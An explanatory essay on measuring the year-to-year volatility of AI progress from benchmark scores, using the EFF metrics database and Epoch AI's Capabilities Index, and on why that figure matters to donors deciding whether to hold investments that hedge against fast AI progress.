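# The Volatility of AI Progress: Estimating It from Benchmark Scores and Using It to Decide Whether to Hedge

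## What the volatility of AI progress is, and why a hedger needs it

The volatility of AI progress is how much the yearly rate of improvement varies around its average. Most efforts to measure AI progress estimate how fast systems improve on average and whether the pace is increasing. A planner who knows only the average can estimate roughly where AI should be in five years, but not how far off that estimate might be. Some donors who fund work on the risks of AI have wondered whether to own investments that rise in value when AI improves faster than expected, and the answer depends partly on how large such surprises tend to be.

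### Volatility and log growth

Take two invented technologies, each with a performance score that changes once a year.

| Year | Growth, steady technology | Growth, erratic technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | −10% |
| 2 | 22% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 18% | −10% |
| 5 | 22% | 50% |
| Average growth rate | 20% | 20% |
| Volatility | 2% | 30% |

Volatility here is the standard deviation of yearly growth. For the erratic technology, growth is 30 points from the average in four of the five years and equal to the average in the other. The squared distances add up to 3,600. Dividing by four (one less than the number of years, the usual correction for a small sample) gives 900. The square root of 900 is 30, so the volatility is 30 points.

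The two technologies have the same average growth rate, but after five years the steady one has multiplied its score by 2.49 and the erratic one by only 2.19. Average percentage growth is misleading because percentage changes do not add up over time. For example, a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves a value 25% below where it started. Log growth, the natural logarithm of the ratio of this year's value to last year's, does add up. A 50% rise is a log growth of 0.405, and the one-third fall that exactly cancels it is a log growth of −0.405. The steady technology's log growth averages 0.182 a year and the erratic one's averages 0.157, which explains why the steady one grew more over the five years. The volatilities of their log growth are about 2% and 26%.

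Log growth also makes it easy to calculate volatility over several years. If each year's surprise is independent of the last, volatility over a longer period is the yearly figure multiplied by the square root of the number of years. In a 2022 analysis of how donors concerned about AI should invest, Michael Dickens estimated yearly volatility at between about 4% and 20%. If average log growth is 0.2 a year, the middle outcome after five years is a 2.7-fold improvement. About two-thirds of outcomes fall between 2.5-fold and 3.0-fold at 4% volatility, and between 1.7-fold and 4.3-fold at 20%. The true spread is wider if fast years tend to follow fast years.

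### Correlation and covariance

A hedger also needs to know how an investment moves in relation to AI progress. Correlation is how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (in lockstep). Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both volatilities.

Suppose AI progress has a volatility of 15%, a basket of AI shares has a volatility of 25%, and the correlation between them is 0.2. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.25, or 0.0075. In a year when AI progress is 15 points above its average, the basket returns 5 points more than usual on average (0.2 × 25). Returns still vary around that higher average with a standard deviation of almost 25 points, so a donor who bought the basket as protection could easily lose money in a year of fast progress. Raising the correlation to 0.4 doubles the covariance. Cutting the volatility of AI progress to 5% divides the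 covariance by three, even if the correlation stays the same.

### Roth Tran's endowments

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value in scenarios where a donor's money is needed most. The idea began with charitable foundations. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2015) asked how a foundation should treat shares in a firm whose business conflicts with its mission, such as a tobacco firm in the case of a lung cancer charity. Socially responsible investors sell such shares. Other foundations keep a "firewall" between their investing and their grant-making, and buy whatever offers the best return for its risk. Roth Tran objected that both approaches overlook covariance. If tobacco firms earn more when more people smoke, they earn more just when an anti-smoking charity has most use for extra money. The charity might therefore do best to own *more*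 tobacco stock than an ordinary investor would.

Her model runs in a fixed order. A foundation starts with an endowment, a₀, and faces some bad activity at level b₀. It divides the endowment among assets. Then a shock arrives which moves the bad activity to a new level, b₁, and at the same time settles what the assets return, leaving the foundation with a₁. Only now does the foundation spend its money, and the spending brings the bad activity down to b₂. The foundation's utility, a number for how well the world serves its aims, falls as b₂ rises. Shifting a little money from asset k to asset j changes the utility it can expect by

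a₀ × Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + a₀ × E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k]

where U_A is the marginal utility of assets (how much good one more dollar would do), r_j and r_k are the two returns, Cov is covariance and E is the average over all the ways things might turn out. The second half of the expression is familiar to any investor: does j earn more than k on average? The first half is Roth Tran's addition. It is positive when j tends to beat k in the states of the world where a dollar does the most good.

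That favours tobacco stock only if a dollar does more good when smoking rates are high, and Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. Damage may accelerate, as with habitat loss, where losing the last of a species' habitat does far more harm than losing the first part. Or the remedy may reduce the problem by a fixed proportion. An advertising campaign that persuades a given fraction of smokers to quit helps more people, for the same money, when there are more smokers. If neither condition holds, the foundation gains nothing from the covariance.

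Roth Tran then splits the covariance into a part that comes from the whole market and a part specific to the firm. The market part can matter on its own. For example, a charity that retrains unemployed workers needs money most in a slump, so it might avoid shares that fall hard with the market. But mission hedging proper relies on the firm-specific part, a risk that ordinary investors remove by diversifying and that a foundation may want to keep to some extent.

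The basic model assumes that buying the shares does not increase the bad activity. Roth Tran relaxes this assumption later in the paper, finds little agreement on how large the effects are, and concludes that foundations have to judge case by case. A Federal Reserve working paper, Roth Tran (2017), developed the argument further. The journal version, *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), presents it as the first model of this type of investment decision.

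### From objectionable firms to any investment that pays at the right time

Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea from foundations to individual donors, governments and even career choices, and he counted AI risk among the causes it might suit. He gave the example of a climate donor who has $1 million to invest and faces two equally likely futures, one mild and one severe. $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild future and 100 in the severe one. A diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Fossil fuel shares earn $10,000 in the mild future and $60,000 in the severe one, an average of only $35,000. But those profits buy 3,050 years of healthy life on average, compared with 2,750 for the diversified portfolio.

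The fossil fuel shares do better only because of covariance. Multiplying their average profit by average effectiveness gives 1,925 healthy years, and the other 1,125 come from having more money in the future where it is more effective. But the example's assumptions favour hedging. The fossil fuel shares do better only if money is at least four times as effective in the severe future, and Hillebrandt assumed ten times. The example also counts only the profits. If the donor spends the original million as well, the hedge still gains 300 healthy years, but that is an improvement of only about half of one per cent on a base of 57,750.

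Jonathan Harris, who studies investing by altruists, dropped the requirement that the investment be objectionable. A correlation between returns and the impact of a dollar raises the expected good, whether or not high impact coincides with a bad state of the world. For example, a donor who promotes meat substitutes might find the work more promising if substitutes sold well. Shares in the companies that make them would bring this donor more money when each dollar does more good, but would make good outcomes better and bad outcomes worse. This is mission leverage, the opposite of a hedge, and it can still be worthwhile. In *A Framework for Investing with Altruism* (2021), Harris treats the benefit as a "mission-correlated premium", which he considers alongside an investment's financial return and its direct effects on the world. In a companion paper, *Investing for Impact in General Equilibrium*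 (2021), he suggests that these premia may be the main difference between many altruistic investors and ordinary ones.

### The case of AI

Donors worried about AI often fund alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. This research may be worth more when AI moves fast. One argument for this compares research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might turn out to be crucial. If powerful AI is fifty years away, other people will have plenty of time to draw the same idea, so a donor who funds it today mostly makes it arrive sooner. The donor is much more likely to fund an idea that nobody else would have found in time if powerful AI is only ten years away. On this view, donors should want more money if AI advances quickly, and the obvious way to get it is to hold assets that gain value when that happens.

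The premise is debatable. Very fast progress might leave no time to turn money into research, or might attract so many other funders that an extra dollar achieves less. If money is worth less in the fast world, then by the same logic a hedger should own fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor.

Dickens reduced the decision to three inputs: how the value of money depends on AI progress, how volatile AI progress is, and how closely the best available investment moves with it. The last two are multiplied together in the covariance, so the investment offers little protection if either is low, even when the other is high. The volatility is also hard to estimate, because AI progress has no agreed unit. A lung cancer charity can look up how many people smoke, but any estimate for AI progress has to start from a stand-in such as test scores, industry revenue, model size or forecasts.

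### Why the average rate drops out

The list leaves out the speed of AI progress because speed does not affect the choice of hedge, provided that the donor knows it. A hedge protects against unexpected changes, and a known speed raises or lowers the value of money by the same proportion in every future. In Hillebrandt's example, doubling the effectiveness of money in both futures turns 3,050 and 2,750 into 6,100 and 5,500. The stakes are higher, but the fossil fuel shares win by the same proportion. Speed still matters a great deal to whether the donor should fund alignment research at all.

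A donor who cannot tell whether the long-run average growth rate is 20% or 40% a year could face a large surprise. That uncertainty is part of the volatility, even if past yearly growth looks smooth.

### Hedging is not a bet that AI shares are cheap

Many people favour AI shares because they think the market underestimates how fast AI will improve, and that the shares will therefore earn more than their price implies. This is an attempt to beat the market rather than a hedge, and it would appeal just as much to someone saving for retirement. It concerns the second half of Roth Tran's expression, the difference in average returns. Mission hedging concerns the first half, so a mission hedger can believe that every share is correctly priced. Donors can check whether they are hedging by asking whether they would still want the extra AI shares if those shares had the same expected return as a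 global index fund.

Someone who wants to beat the market needs a view of the average growth rate that differs from the one already in share prices, while a hedger needs to know the volatility and the correlation. Both reasons can hold for the same donor, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### What the hedge competes with

Money put into a hedge asset could have been invested elsewhere. The usual alternative is the mean-variance optimal portfolio, which offers the best expected return for its risk when the investor ignores the mission target (the quantity the donor is hedging, here AI progress). In practice this portfolio is a broad mix of assets, and diversification raises compound growth for a given average return because it lowers volatility. Average log growth is lower than the simple average return by roughly half the square of the volatility. The gap is about 1.1 percentage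 points a year for a broad market fund with 15% volatility and 4.5 points for a basket of AI shares with 30% volatility. Even if both had the same simple average return, the AI basket's compound growth would be more than 3 points a year lower.

How much a donor should worry about such risk depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as wealth grows. At a value of 1, doubling a donor's wealth halves the value of the next dollar, and at 2 it reduces it to a quarter. Analysts commonly assume that relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. *CRRA Portfolio Choice with Two Risky Assets* traces this assumption through the portfolio models that Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson published in 1969.

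Donors with low risk aversion may want more risk than a broad portfolio carries. They can get it through leverage, which means investing borrowed money to raise both expected return and risk. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a volatility of 10%. An investor who borrows an equal sum at 2% interest and puts it into the same portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 20%. A basket of AI shares with the same volatility but an expected return of 7% returns 3 percentage points less on average, so it is the better purchase only if its covariance with AI progress is worth at least that much to the donor.

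## Estimates from averaged benchmark scores

Dickens's most direct estimate of the volatility of AI progress is 15.4% a year. It is based on scores from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Other people had collected the scores but had studied average improvement and trends, so Dickens used their data to calculate the volatility himself.

### The data

The scores came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, which began collecting them in 2017. EFF wanted to know which types of AI would need legal, political and safety work, and it couldn't find a single place that listed the best results on well-defined tests. It gathered scores from blog posts, review articles and websites that tracked particular subfields, and filled gaps from research papers.

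Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)*, arranged the scores in three levels. A problem is an ability, such as recognising what is in a picture. A metric is a way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a score on a particular test set. A measurement is one algorithm's score on one date. Coverage was very uneven, with chess ratings going back to 1984, error rates for reading handwritten digits to 2002, and scores on Atari video games only to 2012. Dickens's copy of the data ran to 2019, with chess as the only metric until 2003 and few others until 2015.

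### Why inverse loss

Dickens measured performance by inverse loss, which is one divided by the error rate or other loss. If a system's accuracy on a test rises from 90% to 92%, its error rate falls from 10% to 8%, and its inverse loss rises from 10 to 12.5. Inverse loss has then grown by 25%, while accuracy has grown by about 2%. On this scale, cutting errors from 2% to 1% counts as much as cutting them from 20% to 10%. Inverse loss is undefined for a perfect score because the calculation would divide by zero.

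Dickens considered using the negative logarithm of the loss instead. He preferred inverse loss because it grows by multiplication, as investments do, while the negative logarithm grows by addition. His model of the hedging decision combines AI progress with investment returns, and the mathematics is easier if both grow the same way. For a single metric, the choice does not affect the volatility of log growth. In the example, the log growth of inverse loss is ln(1.25), or 0.223, and the negative logarithm of the loss rises by the same amount.

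The choice between inverse loss and accuracy makes a very large difference. ImageNet, a contest in classifying photographs, is a good case for trying both. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Eckersley and Nasser, records the yearly contest error rates below, and the growth figures are calculated from them.

| Year | Error rate | Growth in accuracy | Growth in inverse loss | Log growth in inverse loss |
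|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 3% | 9% | 0.090 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 13% | 57% | 0.451 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 6% | 40% | 0.335 |
| 2014 | 7.4% | 5% | 59% | 0.461 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 4% | 108% | 0.730 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 1% | 19% | 0.176 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 1% | 33% | 0.284 |

The same eight results give average log growth of 36% a year and a volatility of 21% when measured by inverse loss, but 4% for both when measured by accuracy. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so its growth must shrink as systems approach a perfect score, however fast they are improving. That is a good reason to avoid using accuracy, but it also means that any volatility estimate depends partly on the choice of scale.

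The dates of the results also add some noise. The 2015 result came 16 months after the 2014 one, and the 2016 result followed less than ten months later. These unequal gaps make progress look faster in 2015 and slower in 2016 than it was. Adjusting every gap to a full year lowers the estimated volatility from 21% to 19%.

### Averaging across metrics, then taking logs

For each year, Dickens calculated the growth of every metric available in the database and averaged the results. He then took the logarithm of each year's average and calculated the mean and standard deviation of these logarithms.

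The order of these steps affects the answer. Suppose that in one year the error rate halves on one metric and does not change on another. Inverse loss is multiplied by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second, which averages to 1.5, a log growth of 0.405. Averaging the losses instead gives a multiple of 0.75, and inverting that gives a log growth of only 0.288. Taking logs before averaging gives 0.347 whether the measure is loss or inverse loss.

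Averaging before taking logs also gives a lot of weight to extreme results. On the Atari game *Assault*, the best recorded score rose about seventeenfold, from 628 in 2012 to 10,951 in 2015. If one metric out of 25 rose that much in a single year while the other 24 grew by 20%, the year's log growth would be 0.61. Taking logs first would give 0.29. A few years with such jumps would raise both the average growth rate and the volatility, even if most of the field progressed smoothly.

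### How precise the estimates are

Dickens calculated the volatility for three periods. He had worried that it would depend heavily on which years he chose, but the three figures were almost the same.

| Period | Yearly figures | Average log growth | Volatility | 95% interval for volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2019 | 35 | 10.7% | 15.4% | 12% to 20% |
| 2010–2019 | 10 | 29.6% | 15.8% | 11% to 29% |
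| 2015–2019 | 5 | 40.6% | 15.7% | 9% to 45% |

The intervals in the last column come from the textbook formula for the sampling error of a standard deviation, not from Dickens's essay. The formula assumes that each year's growth is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. It multiplies the estimate by √((n − 1)/χ²), where n is the number of years and χ² takes an upper and a lower value from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five years those values are 11.14 and 0.484, so the interval runs from 15.7% × √(4/11.14) = 9.4% to 15.7% × √(4/0.484) = 45.1%.

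Five years of data are thus compatible with volatilities that differ by a factor of almost five. More data narrow the interval only slowly, and it would take about 190 years of yearly figures to bring it within a tenth of the estimate on either side.

### Did volatility hold steady?

Dickens read the agreement between the three periods as weak evidence that volatility had not increased, although progress had accelerated. He added that anyone who expects further acceleration should use a higher figure.

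But the periods overlap. All three include 2015 to 2019, and two include the full ten years from 2010. Those ten years also account for 72% of the squared deviations behind the full-period figure of 15.4%, because their growth was so far above the long-run average. The three estimates were likely to look similar because they share much of their data.

A better test compares periods that do not overlap. Dickens did not publish figures for such periods, but they can be calculated from his table. An average of 10.7% over 35 years adds up to 374.5 points of log growth. The last ten years, at 29.6% each, account for 296 of them. That leaves 78.5 points for the 25 years from 1985 to 2009, or 3.1% a year.

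The same subtraction works for volatility. Over a period of n years, the squares of the yearly figures add up to (n − 1)s² + nm², where s is the volatility and m is the average. This sum is about 12,071 for the whole period and 11,008 for the last ten years, which leaves roughly 1,062 for the first 25. Subtracting the average's contribution (25 × 3.14², or 246) leaves 816. Dividing by 24 and taking the square root gives a volatility of 5.8%. The same method gives the volatility of each half of the last ten years for comparison.

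| Period | Average log growth | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–2009 | 3.1% | about 6% |
| 2010–2014 | 18.6% | about 4% |
| 2015–2019 | 40.6% | 15.7% |

The figure for 2010–2014 is approximate because Dickens's published numbers are rounded. Anything from about 1% to 5% is possible.

Measured volatility was low until 2014 and then roughly tripled or quadrupled. The 95% interval is about 5% to 8% for 1985–2009 and 11% to 29% for the following decade.

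Volatility over the full period, 15.4%, is much higher than volatility before 2015 because growth sped up. Differences between the average growth rates of these three periods account for about 77% of the sum of squared deviations. Measured around each period's own average, volatility over the 35 years was about 8%.

Whether the estimate should include the acceleration depends on what the donor could have foreseen. The 15.4% figure treats each year's growth as a random departure from a constant 10.7%. A donor who knew in 1985 that growth would rise from 3% to 41% a year would have faced much less uncertainty than that, and one who expected it to stay at 3% would have faced more.

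### Chess ratings are not losses

The low early figure may be a result of how chess entered the calculation, so the increase from it is not enough to conclude that AI progress itself became three or four times as volatile.

Chess programs have Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of games. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A 400-point advantage always corresponds to odds of ten to one, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted results unchanged but lower the percentage growth. Elo ratings also have no inverse loss, because they are not error rates.

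The notebook's yearly chess ratings come mainly from a Swedish computer chess association. The top rating on the association's list rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,759 in 2002. Treated as an ordinary quantity, the rating had an average log growth of 2.9% a year and a volatility of 2.7%. The list has no entry for 1994, so these figures spread the growth from 1993 to 1995 evenly over two years. The average is close to the 3.1% calculated from Dickens's data for 1985–2009, so he probably used the ratings in this form.

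If we convert the rating differences into odds, the odds in favour of the newer program grew by an average of 36% a year in logs, with a volatility of 29%. On that scale, early computer chess was more volatile than the average of all the metrics in 2015–2019. So whether volatility appears to have risen sharply or fallen since the 1980s depends on the scale used for the ratings.

A single entry can also change the estimate when there is only one metric. EFF's data include IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a rating of 2,725 taken from an answer on Quora. No entry on the Swedish list reached that rating until 2002. The frontier is the best score that any system has reached by a given date, and including Deep Blue in it raises the volatility of the plain ratings from 2.7% to 4.2%.

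Atari scores raise a similar problem. They have no fixed maximum from which to calculate an error, and how hard it is to double a score depends on the game's scoring rules.

### What averaging more metrics does to volatility

The number of metrics in the data also grew from one to dozens, which would change measured volatility even if every metric were on a sensible scale.

Part of a metric's yearly movement is common to the whole field. For example, a better way of training neural networks might improve image recognition, translation and game-playing in the same year. The rest is specific to the metric, such as a clever trick that works on only one test. When metrics are averaged, specific surprises partly cancel out and common ones do not. If the specific parts are independent of each other and equally large, then

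variance of the average = common variance + specific variance / number of metrics

where variance is the square of volatility. Take a common volatility of 10% and a specific volatility of 40%.

| Number of metrics | Volatility of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 25 | 13% |
| 100 | 11% |

With one metric, the variance is 0.01 + 0.16, or 0.17, and the volatility is 41%. With 25 metrics, the variance is 0.01 + 0.0064, or 0.0164, and the volatility is 13%. Only the number of metrics differs between the two cases, so if a database grew from one metric to 25, measured volatility would fall by more than two-thirds even if underlying volatility were constant. If measured volatility had stayed level as the database grew, underlying volatility would probably have risen.

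A donor hedging AI progress as a whole cares mainly about the common part. An unexpected advance on one Atari game hardly affects the value of alignment research and is unlikely to affect the price of AI shares. An average of many metrics is therefore more useful to the donor than a single metric, but it still contains some specific noise. If the 2015–2019 average covered 25 metrics, each with a specific volatility of 40%, the common part of the 15.7% would be 13.5%. With a specific volatility of 60%, it would be about 10%.

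The cancellation is weaker than the formula implies because the specific parts are not independent. EFF's data list each Atari game as a separate metric, but researchers usually test an algorithm on many games at once. One paper from February 2015 has entries for *Alien*, *Amidar* and *Assault*, and later papers also report scores on all three. A good year for game-playing algorithms therefore improves scores on many metrics at the same time.

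If the specific parts of the 25 metrics have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the volatility of the average is 25% instead of 13%, and adding more metrics of the same kind would barely reduce it. In a simple average, this would look like volatility in AI as a whole, even though much of it came from one branch of research that had many tests. This may help explain why measured volatility was so much higher after 2014, when many of the Atari results arrived.

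### Gaps and errors in the database

Dickens wanted to follow the state of the art, but the database also included other results. In *AI metrics*, Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to prioritize results at or near the frontier, but they also accepted some that were interesting for other reasons. Anyone using the data therefore has to separate new records from the rest.

The handwritten-digit test MNIST shows how much this matters. The lowest error rate entered for 2010 was 0.35%, the only one for 2011 was 0.69%, and the lowest for 2012 was 0.23%. The frontier did not move in 2011, because the 0.35% system still existed, but the yearly best entries would imply that AI became half as good at reading digits that year and then three times as good in 2012. Over 2007 to 2013, yearly best entries give a volatility of 57%, while the running record gives 15%. Average growth is 9% a year in both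 cases, so a researcher who estimates only the trend might never notice the problem.

Wrong dates have a similar effect. Eckersley and Nasser warned that for roughly the first hundred measurements, they had not carefully checked which revision of a paper first reported the result. Misdating a large improvement from December to the following January would barely change the long-run average but would make one year look slow and the next look fast.

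EFF has since archived the notebook, with a notice that the project was active in 2017 and has had no updates since. Dickens's copy nevertheless included scores up to 2019. Outsiders may have added the later ones through the public code repository, as EFF had invited them to do. Scores for the last years of his series were probably collected less consistently than those for earlier years. If nobody updates a metric, it either drops out of the average or looks as if progress on it has stopped, depending on how the calculation handles gaps.

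The data also end before general-purpose language models became the main measure of progress, and most entries record systems built or trained for a single task, such as playing chess or labelling photographs. The 15.4% figure is therefore best treated as a historical estimate for the period the data cover.

Dickens suggested repeating the calculation with Papers with Code, a much larger public collection of benchmark results. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), Meta, which owned the site, shut it down without notice in July 2025, when it held 9,327 leaderboards. Codesota promotes itself as a successor, so its account may not be impartial. Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) describes a revived version whose leaderboards can hold several metrics for each benchmark.

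Even a complete and current collection would still have the problems of mixed scales and changing metrics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses them by fitting results from many benchmarks to a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability score, does the same.

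## Estimates from indices that put many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' results on many benchmarks. The index starts in 2023, so it covers the general-purpose language models that EFF's database missed.

Epoch uses the index to measure how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has changed, but the same scores can also give a rough estimate of volatility. Since 2023 the best score has risen by 11 to 16 points a year on average. The standard deviation of the yearly gain is 4 to 9 points, depending on which day of the year the measurement starts.

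### Capability, difficulty and slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the statistical model behind the index. Every AI model has a capability, C. Every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The AI model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. It is close to 0% for models much too weak for the test, then rises almost linearly, and levels off near 100% for models much too strong for it.

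The slope determines how wide the middle part is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model must gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13.

The researchers can't observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so they estimate them all together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

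Overlapping results let us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an early benchmark and a late one both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the early benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 80% on the early benchmark and 20% on the late one. A score of 80% means odds of four to one, which correspond to a gap of ln(4)/0.1, or about 14 points. The newer model is therefore about 14 points above the early benchmark's difficulty and, by the same calculation, 14 points below the late one's. A third model that scores 50% on the late benchmark must then be about 28 points more capable than the old model.

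The result depends heavily on the model in the middle. If it had scored 90% on the early benchmark instead of 80%, the gap between the oldest and newest models would be 36 points. A real fit has many models that link benchmarks in this way, but the links are weaker at the frontier because few models do well on the newest benchmarks. Most results there lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and according to the paper, its fit probably overestimates somewhat how hard those benchmarks are.

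The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. In the original paper, predicted scores matched actual ones fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, which show how much a model's score depends on the choice of tests.

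### Anchors, error margins and revisions

Someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit, because the fit does not determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The original paper gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Judging by those two models, one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points.

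Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for every score except those of the two anchor models, which it fixes by definition. In its table of 1 September 2026, the interval runs from 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and from 156 to 161 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Any error in measuring the anchor models shifts or stretches the other models' scores.

In November 2026 Epoch replaced its method with a Bayesian one, which starts from a wide range of possible values for each quantity and uses the benchmark results to work out how likely each value is. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new method also allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

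Because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, adding a new one can change the scores of old models. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161. By September its score was 162.5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the September table and 152 on a later page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Bogaart and colleagues report that the Bayesian method alone changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

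Corrections to the tests have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current fit and explains how Epoch adjusts for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in at least 40% of its questions, so Epoch rescaled the scores to count the highest achievable result as 100%.

Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that even the treatment of perfect scores affects the index. The Bayesian method cannot use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. Under the formula above, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI implies 11 more points of capability than a score of 99%. A model's other results reduce the effect, but the best models have the most scores near 100%.

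Anyone estimating volatility should take every year's score from the same edition of the index. If they used the record score Epoch announced each year, their estimate would mix revisions to the index with AI progress.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A change in the average rate of progress adds to measured volatility, as the averaged benchmark scores showed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for such a change by fitting two connected straight lines to the record scores and estimating where they meet. In the best fit, the rate rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points a year.

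The increase was 1.95-fold, just short of the doubling the researchers required to count it as an acceleration. They also tried the method on simulated data in which the rate never changed. It still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions, so its results are weak evidence by themselves.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more convincing because it fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models and compared how well each one predicted later models. On three of four measures, including ECI, the best choice was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of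 data from before reasoning models.

The reported rates depend on how Epoch AI divides the data. Epoch earlier estimated a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. In its September 2026 analysis, it estimated 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for non-reasoning models. The newer figures compare two types of model that overlapped for several months, so they are not rates for two successive periods.

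Progress since the break has been very smooth. The 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 have a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points around Epoch's trend line (calculated from its table). But donors could not have used that line to avoid surprises in September 2024, when only the first reasoning models existed. A forecast based on earlier records would have been too low.

The smooth period may also be over. Bogaart and colleagues give scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Those are about 4 and 6 points above the line Epoch had fitted to earlier models. Fable's score is at the upper edge of the range in which Epoch expected 90% of new records to fall. The change of method may explain about a point of the difference, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is only one data point.

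### Yearly gains in the record

Epoch has not published a yearly volatility for ECI. The figures below are calculated from its September 2026 table, plus the November scores for the two newest records.

On 15 March of each year from 2023 to 2026, the best scores so far were 126.2 (GPT-4), 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus), 142.7 (o1) and 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro). The yearly gains were 0.3, 16.2 and 15.9 points, with an average of 10.8 and a standard deviation of 9.1. Revisions to the index change the standard deviation only slightly. It is 8.3 in an earlier edition, where the best scores were 125.8, 126.9, 142.7 and 157.9.

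On 15 September of the same four years, the best scores were 126.2 (GPT-4), 136.6 (o1-mini), 150.0 (GPT-5) and 169 (GPT-6 Astra). The gains are 10.4, 13.4 and 19.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The standard deviation would be 3.3 if Astra's score were the 167 that Epoch gave it at release. The volatility estimated from this index is at least twice as high using March scores as using September scores.

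Other dates help to show which figure is unusual.

| Date of measurement | Yearly gains in points | Average gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 0.3, 16.2, 15.9 | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| 15 May | 2.6, 18.3, 14.7 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| 15 July | 3.8, 17.5, 15.0 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| 31 August | 3.8, 20.0, 12.5 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| 15 September | 10.4, 13.4, 19.0 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| 15 November | 10.4, 13.7, 23.7 | 15.9 | 6.9 |

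Most dates give 7 to 9 points, so September looks like the exception. But the rows are far from independent, because they divide the same few releases in different ways.

### Why the date matters so much

OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and it raised the record by 6.6 points. This jump falls in the first year, which was otherwise slow, if we measure on 15 September, but in the second year, which was already fast, if we measure on 31 August. If OpenAI had released its first reasoning models a week later, the September volatility would have been 9.1 instead of 4.3.

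The March figure is just as fragile. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, one day before the first measurement. Measuring on 13 March instead would put its release after the first measurement, adding the jump to GPT-4 to the first year's gain. Epoch's table leaves out models from 2022, but the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 113, can roughly stand in for the best model before GPT-4. The yearly gains then become 13.6, 16.2 and 15.9 points, and the volatility falls from 9.1 to 1.4.

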